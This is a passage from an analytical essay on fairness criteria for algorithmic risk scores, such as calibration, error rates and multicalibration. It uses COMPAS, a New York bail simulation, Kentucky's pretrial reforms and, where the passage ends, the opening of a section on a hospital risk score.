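A group's error rate depends partly on how a system treats its members and partly on how hard they are to predict. Someone with a chance p of landing heads, for whom the algorithm predicts heads, has a chance 1 − p of being a false positive. If t is the threshold, the expected rates in a group are

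FPR = (sum of 1 − p over everyone with p > t) / (sum of 1 − p over everyone)

FNR = (sum of p over everyone with p < t) / (sum of p over everyone).

The false positive rate in room A is 3/10, because the numerator is 12 × 0.25 = 3 and the denominator is 3 + 8 × 0.875 = 10. In room B it is 4/10, because the numerator is 10 × 0.4 = 4 and the denominator is 4 + 10 × 0.6 = 10. The threshold is 0.5 in both rooms, so the difference comes entirely from the spread of the chances. The chances in room B are close to 0.5, and even the best predictor gets many such cases wrong.

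If half the holders of each kind of coin had gone to each room, every gap in the table would disappear and the false positive rate would be 35% in both rooms, though the algorithm's prediction for each person would be the same. With the actual room assignments, the algorithm could lower room B's false positive rate to 30% only by predicting tails for about a quarter of the people holding 0.6 coins, even though their coins favour heads.

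Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who study fairness in machine learning, call this infra-marginality, a term from earlier work by the legal scholar Ian Ayres on police searches. On their view, an even-handed system treats marginal cases alike, so the least suspicious Black person it flags should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. Error rates can't test this because they average over everyone, including people far from the threshold.

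### Are people enough like coins?

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. Tossing a coin a thousand times reveals its bias without data on any other coin. Nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so a risk score has to be based on the records of similar people. The four researchers accept Hedden's argument for coins, but they think it leaves open whether fairness requires equal error rates and the other statistical criteria when predictions rely on other people's data, as they do in nearly all machine learning.

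Hedden's paper includes a variant that partly meets this objection. In it, an algorithm predicts loan defaults or new crimes from any features, its scores are calibrated, and a lottery assigns the people it scores to two rooms. Error rates may differ widely between the rooms, but nobody has suffered for being in room B. The algorithm can use any number of other people's records, so using such data can't by itself make equal error rates necessary for fairness.

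But neither version includes a group that affects people's features. A lottery assigned people to the rooms, whereas race and sex influence where people live, what they earn and how often police stop them. Hedden acknowledges this difference and answers that one counterexample is enough. It is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it does not refute the narrower claim that fairness requires them where group membership shapes the evidence about members, as it does in courts and banks. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, draw a similar lesson for calibration. They give examples in which violating it is discriminatory and others in which it is not, and conclude that arguments from such examples do not generalize. Defending or rejecting a criterion for real groups therefore requires an argument about those groups.

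### Wishing to be in the other group

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates from the way decisions work. A judge who detains everyone above some level of risk is trading one kind of mistake against another. Write TP, FP, TN and FN for the value of a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative. Detention then has the higher expected value when the probability p of a new arrest satisfies

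p > (TN − FP) / [(TN − FP) + (TP − FN)].

If both correct decisions count as 0, a needless detention as −4 and a missed reoffender as −1, the threshold for detention is an 80% chance of reoffending. Long offers this as a simplification because a needless detention may violate a right as well as do harm.

On Long's account, a fair procedure gives the same harm the same weight whoever suffers it, and miscalibrated scores prevent that. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. The judge will then jail Black defendants who are no more likely to be rearrested than white defendants who go free.

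Unequal false positive rates need not involve an unfair procedure. Long imagines a teacher marking essays from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 essays deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. Section 1 gets 10 Bs, two of them wrong, and section 2 gets 20, four of them wrong. So 10% of the students who deserved an A in section 1 got a B, compared with 40% in section 2. Filbert, one of those four students in section 2, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have marked his essay by the same procedure there. A statistical difference between groups supports a complaint of unfair procedure only if it gives someone a reason to wish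 to be in another group.

The reply works only if the teacher ignores the section, which the figures don't establish. If A essays were equally easy to recognise in both sections, a teacher who ignored the section would misjudge the same share of them in each. So either the A essays in section 2 look more like B essays, or the teacher is marking doubtful essays down in section 2 because most essays there deserve a B. In the second case Filbert has a good complaint, even though the grades are equally reliable in both sections.

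Race also differs from a course section because it may affect the evidence being judged. Filbert's essay would have been the same in either section, but if a Black defendant had been white, police might have stopped him less often and his record might be shorter. If so, a defendant who would not have reoffended may have good reason to wish he had been white.

Two further points in Long's paper are more persuasive. The first is that equal false positive rates can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. If a city used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equalizing the rates would mean a higher threshold for Black applicants, and some of them would be refused money that white applicants with the same risk received. Long also suspects that requiring equal rates is appealing because it resembles a fair lottery. If 150 people are all known to be fit for a trip and 30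 must stay at home, each should have the same 20% chance of exclusion, whether they are men or women. But a court doesn't know which defendants would not be rearrested, so it can't hold such a lottery among them.

### A repaired version of equalized odds

The philosopher David Gray Grant defends a version of equalized odds that the coin example does not refute. The usual version sorts people by what happened later, so predicting heads for a person with a 0.75 coin counts as an error if the coin lands tails. Grant sorts people by what was true of them at the time of the decision, so anyone whose coin favours heads is a positive however it lands. The algorithm then classifies all 40 people correctly, and both error rates are zero in both rooms.

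For a defendant, the corresponding fact is how disposed he was to reoffend on the day of the bail hearing. People who are in fact equally safe to release should run the same risk of a wrong decision, whatever their race. Grant is concerned with a particular injustice he calls "evidentiary unfairness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, poor people who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble find this hard to show because they share so many features with people who would not.

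This seems to describe the COMPAS critics' concern better than the error rates they counted. But it is much harder to measure, because ProPublica's data don't distinguish a dangerous man who happened to stay out of trouble for two years from one who was never dangerous. Grant's version still conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, so accepting it brings back the choice that Hedden hoped to have removed.

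### Evidence of unfairness

A rule that bars women from applying for a job is itself unfair treatment, whatever the other facts are. A workforce that is 95% male is only evidence of unfair treatment, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the imbalance. Hedden accepts that a gap in error rates may also be evidence of unfairness.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives can suggest unfairness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her reasoning, a court makes a moral judgment when it decides how many harmless people it will jail to stop one dangerous person, and it should make that judgment in the same way for Black and white defendants. If one group suffers many false positives for each false negative and another group few, somebody may be judging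 the two groups by different standards. Hellman says only that this may be so, because the ratio also depends on base rates. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King reach a similar position from the idea that a decision-maker should care equally about every group, and they treat a difference in the ratio as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

The coin example supports this caution. The false positive rate is three times the false negative rate in room A and equal to it in room B, even though a threshold of 0.5 gives both mistakes the same weight in both rooms. For COMPAS, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants. Such a gap is evidence of unfairness only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when a score is unfair than when it is fair. Given Broward County's base rates, a score that treated both races alike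 would probably have produced a gap in the same direction. The same figures would be far more worrying if the two groups had equal base rates and similar distributions of risk.

Equal care can require unequal ratios. Long notes that there are many reasons to think pretrial detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities. If so, a court that weighed harm equally would set a higher threshold for detaining Black defendants, producing fewer false positives and more false negatives among them. Equal ratios would then suggest that the court was ignoring the difference in harm.

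### Worse predictions for a disadvantaged group

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone go further than Hellman and hold that some gaps in accuracy are unfair in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. They add that people who endorse such a model reinforce injustice, especially when past injustice is why it works badly.

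Hedden's algorithm is wrong twice as often in room B as in room A. But room B is not disadvantaged, and nobody could predict its coins any better, so the example meets neither part of the definition and is not a counterexample to it. A pulse oximeter that misreads dark skin meets both parts. COMPAS is a harder case. By ProPublica's count, it misclassified 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants. That difference is small, and we can't tell from the counts whether a better questionnaire would have narrowed it.

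Lazar and Stone don't think predictions and outcomes alone can show whether an algorithm is unfair. We also need to know why a group is badly off, what it would take to build a better model, and how much loss of accuracy for everyone else is reasonable. This makes their standard harder to apply than an equation, but it explains why the same statistical gap can matter between racial groups and not between people in different rooms.

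### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Hedden's positive argument for calibration is that if a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 70% chance in one group and a 50% chance in another, anyone using the scores would have to believe different things about two people with the same score because they belong to different groups. Writers on the subject usually make this point by saying that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone.

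Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that they do not, because every real person belongs to many groups at once. In her example, everyone has a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of the outcome. The table shows the share of each group for whom the outcome occurs, assuming the eight smallest groups are the same size.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
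|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her score of 8 means an 80% chance if we classify her as white, 67.5% if we classify her as a woman, and 70% if we use her race, sex, and age. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the frequencies don't determine which one applies to her. Saying that calibration by race makes scores mean the same thing amounts to saying that race is the right class for everybody.

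COMPAS was in this position in Broward County, where its scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex.

No imperfect score can be calibrated for every group. For example, the people who scored 0.8 and did not reoffend are a group whose reoffending rate is 0. A defender of calibration could reasonably require it only for groups that can be identified in advance. The labels on Hedden's coins meet this weaker requirement. Because each label gives the coin's true chance, the labels are calibrated for left-handed people, people under 30 and any other group identified before the toss. Real scores don't come with such a label. The coin case also hides the difficulty of calibrating for many groups, because all it tells us about each person is their coin and their room.

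Hu considers a weaker claim for calibration, that it guarantees only that Black defendants with a given score are, on average, as risky as white defendants with that score. She calls this "cold comfort", since nobody receives a score as the average member of a race. But the guarantee has some value, because a judge who knew only a defendant's score and race would have no reason to adjust the score for race. This protection can fail once the judge knows more. In Hu's figures, 70% of Black women and 65% of white women with a score of 8 have the outcome, so race becomes informative again for a judge who also knows the defendant's sex.

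### Calibrating for many groups at once

Multicalibration, which the computer scientist Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a partial remedy. It requires a score to be calibrated for a long list of overlapping groups. A program goes through the list, shifts the scores of any group whose average score differs from its actual rate, and then checks the list again. Each correction reduces the squared error of the scores, so with a fixed tolerance the process must end.

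Hu's figures show why one correction isn't enough. Lowering the women's score to 67.5% and raising the men's to 92.5% restores calibration by sex. But the scores are then no longer calibrated by race, since 70% of the Black women with the new score have the outcome, compared with 65% of the white women. Correcting for race and sex together fixes that, and eventually each of the eight groups has its own score. Emily's would be 70%. But her job, address and medical history could define still narrower groups, which would eventually contain too few past cases to give a reliable rate.

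Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein (2023) used a related method to reconcile models whose predictions differ. Suppose one model gives a large set of people an average chance of 70% and another gives the same people 40%. At least one average is wrong, and comparing both with past records can show which. Correcting it makes that model more accurate. After enough corrections, the two models give nearly everyone nearly the same chance, and neither has become less accurate. Tens of thousands of records can be enough.

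The method addresses the practical worry that equally good models might give many people very different scores, with no way to choose between the models. It can't establish Emily's own chance, and two models that agree on her score may both be wrong. Hu grants that such methods improve predictions but denies that they make scores mean the same thing, which would require the right class for every person scored.

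### Looser standards than calibration

The philosopher Benjamin Eva also thinks that requiring any statistical criterion to hold for every group is too demanding. He would apply his own criterion, base-rate tracking, to socially significant groups. It requires the differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates. The coin example can't refute this criterion, because calibrated scores always average out to the base rate, and the average score is 0.5 in both rooms.

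Eva's standard is looser because it allows errors within a group to cancel out. In his example, which Hu reproduces, an algorithm gives drivers with good credit a risk score of 5% and drivers with bad credit 10%. Credit predicts risk among old drivers, whose true risk is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad, but not among young drivers, whose risk is 3.75% either way. Old drivers are therefore safer than young drivers with the same score at 5%, and more dangerous at 10%. Eva considers the algorithm fair to young and old because both groups have an average score of 7.5% and a base rate of 3.75%. Hu objects that the old driver with good credit still gets an unfair score, and that another driver's luckier score does little to make up for it. She also thinks it unfair to sort young drivers by credit, which has no bearing on their driving record. Both objections seem right, and they apply to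 any standard based only on group averages.

Calibration becomes doubtful as a requirement of fairness when nobody can achieve it without using the protected trait. In a variant of his case, Hedden removes the labels from the coins, but everyone knows that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30%. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in room A and 0.3 for everyone in room B. An algorithm that ignores the room has to give everyone the same score, so it can't be calibrated for both rooms. Hedden leaves open whether this is a true dilemma, but says he would rather give up blindness to the group than calibration. That choice would be much less comfortable if the rooms were races.

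Lippert-Rasmussen's *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* tentatively suggests that fairness permits violations of calibration in some cases with unequal base rates. It argues more confidently that views about algorithms should match the views people already hold about discrimination in ordinary hiring. Hardly anyone asks a manager to show that the men and women she calls promising succeed equally often, but that may only be because nobody keeps the records. If records showed that 60% of the men she called promising succeeded and 80% of the women did, people would suspect her of setting a higher bar for women. The comparison with hiring therefore supports investigating such a gap at least as well as it supports ignoring it.

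### One criterion for procedure, others for outcomes

Hinsch (2026) goes beyond suspicion in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, arguing that a scoring procedure treats people equally only if its predictive values are the same across demographic groups, within a tolerable difference, and that no other statistical equality is needed. His reason is that a person's risk of misclassification should be estimated from all the available information, including the prediction itself. False positive rates leave out the prediction and, as Northpointe complained, start from the true outcome.

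Hinsch tests this on an airline passenger who knows that he is not carrying a bomb. The passenger can work out his own risk of a false alarm from the false positive rate, but the security staff can't, because they don't know whether he has a bomb. Hinsch is surely right to deny that staff must always act on what passengers know about themselves.

Hedden's coins are nevertheless a problem for Hinsch. A prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, so by Hinsch's standard the algorithm discriminates against room B. The algorithm could roughly equalize the figures by also predicting heads for about four of the eight people in room A with 0.125 coins, which would lower that room's predictive value to 59%. This would make the predictions worse in room A without helping anyone in room B. The problem arises because the algorithm gives 0.6 coins and 0.75 coins the same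 label, and calibration avoids it by keeping them separate.

Hinsch's other main proposal, which doesn't depend on this criterion, is to separate the fairness of a procedure from the justice of its results. A bank's scores may be equally reliable for everyone and still impose burdens out of proportion to what the bank gains, or leave women underrepresented in senior positions. These are problems of distribution, he argues, and may need a remedy other than a new formula. Hedden makes the same distinction using a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes. He admits that a company selling a risk score usually has no power over taxes, so changing the score may be its only remedy.

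Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the search for fair algorithms is entirely misguided. He calls the link between an algorithm's statistical properties and what happens to people "at best a nebulous relationship", and wants to examine the organizations and politics around each system instead. That approach suits the congestion charge, where the remedy lies outside the formula, but it works less well when a score leads a judge to apply two standards without knowing it, because the statistics are the only way to find out.

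### Requirements, warning signs and neither

Nobody has shown that fairness requires any of the eleven equalities in every case. Calibration within groups comes closest, and Long's argument supports requiring it under certain conditions. If a court takes scores at face value, applies one threshold, and its mistakes would do equal harm in either group, then scores miscalibrated by race lead the court to hold the races to different standards. A developer who can correct this and doesn't is responsible for an unfair procedure. The requirement is weaker where the correction would mean scoring people by their race.

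Unequal error rates, error ratios and predictive values are warning signs, as is a difference between groups in the number of people flagged for each person who turns out positive. An auditor who finds one has to ask whether base rates or the spread of risks could explain it, and whether the records are skewed. If Lazar and Stone are right, lower accuracy for a disadvantaged group is itself unfair whenever somebody could improve it without undue burden.

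Fairness does not require statistical parity, at least for predictions. Violating it is also weak evidence of unfairness, since even a perfect predictor does so whenever base rates differ between groups. People may have good reasons to want jobs or loans spread evenly between groups, but those reasons would apply just as much if no algorithm were involved. Base-rate tracking adds nothing to calibration when scores are strictly calibrated, and when they aren't, a predictor can satisfy it despite making errors, because the errors can cancel out.

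Even perfect calibration by race would not make a score fair. A program could give every defendant in Broward County the base rate for their race as a score, 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. The scores would be perfectly calibrated by race, but with a threshold of 0.5, the program would mark every Black defendant as dangerous and every white defendant as safe.

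## Bail in New York City: the case for scores over human judgment

None of the fairness criteria compares a score with the judge who would otherwise decide alone. If a court stops using COMPAS, a judge at a bail hearing still has to guess, usually within minutes, whether the defendant will come back for trial, and that guess may be less accurate and more prejudiced than the score. Defenders of scoring systems argue that this comparison is the one that matters. A score with unequal error rates may still be fairer than the judgment it replaces.

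### A simulation with New York's court files

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested this claim on 758,027 cases from New York City in which police had arrested someone between 2008 and 2013 and a judge had decided whether to release that person before trial. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the "crime" in the study's main results is mostly missed court dates. Two of the five researchers, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, had also helped to prove that no imperfect score can meet every criterion of fairness.

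The researchers trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race or sex. Their method, gradient-boosted decision trees, builds a series of small branching rules, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56% missed a court date and police rearrested 63%.

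This doesn't show that the algorithm would have decided better, because the court files record what happened only to people a judge released. If the algorithm recommends jailing someone the judge released, we know the result, since a person in jail can't miss court. If it recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, nobody knows what he would have done. Judges may notice things the file leaves out, such as signs of drug use or a family in the courtroom ready to vouch for the defendant. The jailed defendants could therefore be more dangerous than released defendants with identical files, and an algorithm trained on the released ones would underestimate their risk.

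The researchers got around this by using differences between judges. Judges hear whatever cases come up on their shifts, so a lenient judge and a strict one in the same courthouse see similar defendants. Suppose each hears 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The algorithm then picks ten people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known. If six of those ten had missed court, 80 people remain free and 12 of them miss court. The algorithm has then jailed as many people as the strict judge, and three fewer people miss court.

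The algorithm did better than the judges in comparisons of this kind on the real data. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judicial decisions, attributes this partly to stricter judges not concentrating on high-risk defendants when they jail more people.

The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants, including those whom even lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that crime could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or that the number in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime. This matters because judges may have been trying to prevent violence, even though their legal task was to consider whether defendants would return to court. But these figures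 depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar files. The comparison between lenient and strict judges doesn't require that assumption, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

A later study of New York's judges reached a more cautious estimate. Courthouse News reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk, though many of the others may make none. *Man and machine* adds that the effect of replacing every judge's decision with an algorithm's depends on what we assume the judges were trying to achieve.

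The New York researchers also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This model did better at reducing crime than the judges did. It followed their general policy but left out their case-by-case departures from it, so those departures must on the whole have made the decisions worse. The review attributes this to judges giving too much weight to vivid details that carry little information.

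### The results by race

Ranking defendants by risk alone would have slightly raised the Black share of the people in jail, from 57% to 60%. Kleinberg and colleagues then required the algorithm to keep the racial mix of the jail exactly as the judges had left it, and found almost as large a drop in crime, 24.6%. Releasing every racial group at the same rate would have lowered the Black share of the jail to 49%, equal to the Black share of all defendants, and still cut crime by 23.0%.

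The claim that an algorithm can reduce both crime and racial disparity is true of the constrained versions, and somebody has to decide to impose the constraint. By giving up less than two points of a 25-point gain, a city could have had a jail population with the same racial mix as the people its police arrested. But the constraint sets a different threshold for each race, which other defenders of scoring systems consider a mistake.

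### Formulas against experts and amateurs

Psychologists were comparing formulas with expert judgment long before courts used machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical ones, and found hardly any in which the clinicians did better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and behaviour. According to *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, although some studies found no difference and in a few the humans did better. The three studies of reoffending that measured accuracy found people and formulas about equally accurate. Meehl's and Grove's results are therefore better evidence for statistical prediction in general than for its use in court.

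Julia Dressel and Hany Farid raised the same doubt about COMPAS in 2018. They gave people recruited online a short description of a defendant from Broward County, with age, sex, charge and criminal record but not race, and asked whether that person would reoffend within two years. The majority verdict of 20 participants was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. If 20 people recruited online can match COMPAS, a court has little reason to buy it. But the participants also wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white ones. ProPublica had found the same pattern in COMPAS, and its appearance in human predictions made without knowing race supports the defenders' view that it is not peculiar to software.

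Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly identical results. But in three other datasets the algorithms beat the people, by an especially wide margin when participants weren't told immediately after each answer whether they had been right. The algorithms also won when the descriptions contained more risk factors. Judges work under conditions closer to these. They don't learn right away how a release turned out, and, as *Man and machine* points out, they have to pick out what matters from police reports, victims' statements and unstructured clinical assessments. Dressel and Farid had made the human task unusually easy. However, neither experiment tested judges, who have experience that people recruited online lack.

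### Auditing a formula and auditing a person

In 2018, Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Jens Ludwig (another author of the New York study) and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that scoring systems make discrimination easier to prove. A judge or manager who discriminates rarely admits it and may not know it, so an investigator has to infer the motive from remarks and patterns. The builders of a scoring system have to choose a target, a set of past cases and a list of features, and each choice can leave a written trace. An investigator who has the formula can also change one fact about a person and see whether the score changes. For this to work, the four added, the law must require builders to keep these records and open them to inspection.

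In a 2019 newspaper essay, Mullainathan used two of his own studies to argue that bias is easier to find and fix in algorithms than in people. In the early 2000s, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent employers nearly 5,000 invented résumés, and found that applicants with white-sounding names got about 50% more replies than applicants with Black-sounding names. The work took months, and they still couldn't tell what any particular manager was thinking, let alone change it. When he and other researchers later looked for racial bias in a hospital's scoring system, they found it by analysing the system's records, and could work with the manufacturer to fix it.

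Formulas have a clearer advantage over judges in correcting bias than in detecting it. The New York study found judges' errors without access to their thoughts, much as ProPublica found unequal error rates in COMPAS without access to its formula. Both relied on records of decisions and outcomes. A county can replace a formula overnight, but it can't replace a bench of elected judges that quickly. However, an undetected fault in a formula affects everyone it scores, whereas a defendant who gets a bad judge might have had a better one the day before. A court also has to control a formula to correct it, and Broward County could not rewrite COMPAS.

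### One threshold or two

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who used infra-marginality to explain why error rates can mislead, also argue that equalising those rates can hurt the people it is supposed to help. In an abstract for his talk *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, posted on a statistics blog, Goel recommends that decision-makers generally "treat similarly risky people similarly", using the most accurate estimates of risk available, which in practice means applying one threshold to everyone.

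Suppose a court has accurate risk scores for 100 Green and 100 Blue defendants, and at first jails everyone whose risk of a new arrest is 60% or more.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| People with an 80% risk | 40 | 20 |
| People with a 60% risk | 40 | 20 |
| People with a 20% risk | 20 | 60 |
| Would be rearrested if released (base rate) | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| **Threshold of 60% for everyone:** jailed | 80 | 40 |
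| False positive rate | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Rearrests among those released | 4 | 12 |
| **Threshold of 80% for Greens, 60% for Blues:** jailed | 40 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Rearrests among those released | 28 | 12 |

Under the common threshold, a Green who would have stayed out of trouble is three times as likely to go to jail as a Blue who would have. Raising the Greens' threshold to 80% removes the gap and frees 40 Greens, of whom 24 will be rearrested and 16 will not. If people mostly commit crimes near home, and Greens mostly live among Greens, the victims of those crimes will mostly be Green. The 20 Blues with the same 60% risk stay in jail, and they can fairly ask why they are treated differently. The court could instead equalise the rates by jailing more Blues, but it would have to lock up 30 people with a risk of only 20%.

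Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors estimated in 2017 that requiring equal false positive rates would have increased violent crime in Broward County by about 7%, with the same number of people in jail. In the New York simulation, a racial constraint lost only 1.7 points, which suggests that the loss can also be small compared with the gain from better predictions. The two figures measure different crimes under different constraints, so they don't conflict. But they show that the loss depends on the place, and a city would have to estimate its own before deciding that parity would lead to too much crime.

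The example supports using one threshold rather than two, but it doesn't establish what that threshold should be. If the court thought a needless detention was four times as bad as a missed reoffender, it would set the threshold at 80% for both groups. That would free the same 16 harmless Greens, along with 8 harmless Blues, and the false positive rates would be 20% for Greens and 7% for Blues. Greens could still complain about the gap, but most of the harmless Greens, who have the best reason to complain, would be free.

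The case for a common threshold also weakens if arrest records exaggerate the Greens' risk or if detention harms them more. Goel accepts the first point and warns that builders must define and measure the target carefully to avoid reproducing biases in the data. He also says that calibration does not guarantee an equitable decision. But he rejects the idea that imposing an equality on the output can repair a badly measured target.

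### What judges do with a score

In the simulation, the algorithm's ranking determines who goes to jail, but in court the judge sees the score and is free to decide otherwise. The non-profit Criminal Justice Agency has since supported the University of Chicago Crime Lab in building an algorithm for New York City, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge. The best evidence on how judges use scores, however, comes from Kentucky, which has scored defendants since 1976.

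In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) reproduces the twelve questions that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013. A new charge while another case is pending adds 7 points, and most other risk factors add 1 or 2. A total of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A defendant with a pending case (7), an earlier missed court date (2), misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) scores 13. If he also has no verified means of support, he gets one more point and becomes high-risk.

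In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The questions and points used to score risk stayed the same. Before the law, 90% of defendants fell into those two groups, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail.

The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though the formula had not changed. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off of 14, before and after the law, and estimated that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by about 50% for borderline cases. The revised version, Albright (2025), accounts for judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them look, and puts the effect at 30–40%. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among people charged with a misdemeanour who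 had no risk factors. Judges could already tell that these people were low-risk, so Albright thinks the recommendation worked by shifting some of the blame to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime.

White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had given lenient bail to 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. Albright estimates that, among defendants with low or moderate scores, the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Afterwards, Black defendants overall were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If every judge had followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points.

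Defenders of scores can cite the last two numbers, since judges' discretion accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Critics can reply that there was hardly any gap before judges were given the recommendation. But Black defendants did better after the law than before it. Judges had previously been almost equally harsh to everyone, and the reform made them more lenient to both groups, though not equally.

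Few of these judges seem to have applied different rules to their Black and white defendants. When Albright allowed for each judge responding differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of it arose because judges who see more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everybody, so white defendants in their courts lost out in the same way. Statewide, the loss still fell mainly on Black people, and a better formula would not have prevented it.

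The effect on the jails was smaller still. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* used records of more than a million Kentucky cases and found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases. Presumably, some of the people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, and both missed court dates and pretrial crime rose. After accounting for regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention. This doesn't contradict Albright, who measured the bail terms judges set rather than who ended up in jail.

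Judges can also interpret the same information differently depending on whom it describes. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges decided hypothetical cases, some with an estimate of the defendant's risk and some without. Seeing the estimate lowered the chance of a prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor defendants. Judges may decide differently in real cases, but the result suggests that a score does not simply replace prejudice with information.

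The judges are largely responsible for these failures, which is a fair defense of the New York simulation. But a county that adopts a score keeps its judges, and the simulation's gains of 24.7% and 41.9% assume that the algorithm's ranking is final. In Kentucky, judges could overrule the score.

### Jailing people for what they might do

The evidence from New York gives good reason to believe that using a score to decide whom to jail can be more accurate than relying on judges, and can produce less racial disparity if someone requires it. That defeats the argument that courts should reject scores merely because they are biased, but it doesn't follow that courts should jail anyone on a prediction.

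Dressel objects to jailing people before trial at all. "We shouldn't sacrifice anyone's liberty until they've had a fair trial," she told Yale Scientific. A defendant whose risk assessment helped keep him in jail told The Intercept (2020), "I felt like I was being convicted before even being convicted." Neither complaint is about accuracy, and both also apply when a judge makes the prediction without a score.

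Detention before trial can also lead to a conviction, because people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. McKay notes this in describing Keith White, a Kentucky defendant who could not pay $7,500 in bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) objects that studies such as the New York simulation reduce a case to a single prediction and so miss how one decision affects the next. A simulation that counts only missed court dates and people in jail does not measure how detention affects guilty pleas.

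New York State has tried another way to reduce its jail population. A law that took effect in January 2020, and that legislators later narrowed, let people arrested for nonviolent crimes go home without bail, whatever their risk. Yale Scientific cites a forecast by the Center for Court Innovation that the law could cut the number of people detained before trial by 43%, almost the same as the 41.9% reduction in the simulation, without requiring predictions about individuals. However, only the simulation predicted that crime would not rise.

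A supporter of scores can answthat courts will keep detaining some people for what they might do, so it is better to choose them accurately. That is a strong reply to anyone who would leave the choice to judges, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the state may not jail a person for an act he has not committed. Among the 1% of New York defendants whom the algorithm ranked riskiest, 44% of those released by judges came to court as promised. Had judges followed the ranking and jailed the whole group, they would have jailed these people to prevent absences that were not going to happen.

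## A hospital risk score that used cost to stand for illness

American hospitals also rank people by risk, but they do it to decide who gets extra help. A high score benefits the patient, so the patients with reason to complain are those whose scores are too low. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Mullainathan, one of the four researchers, was thinking of this score when he argued that bias is easier to fix in algorithms than in people.

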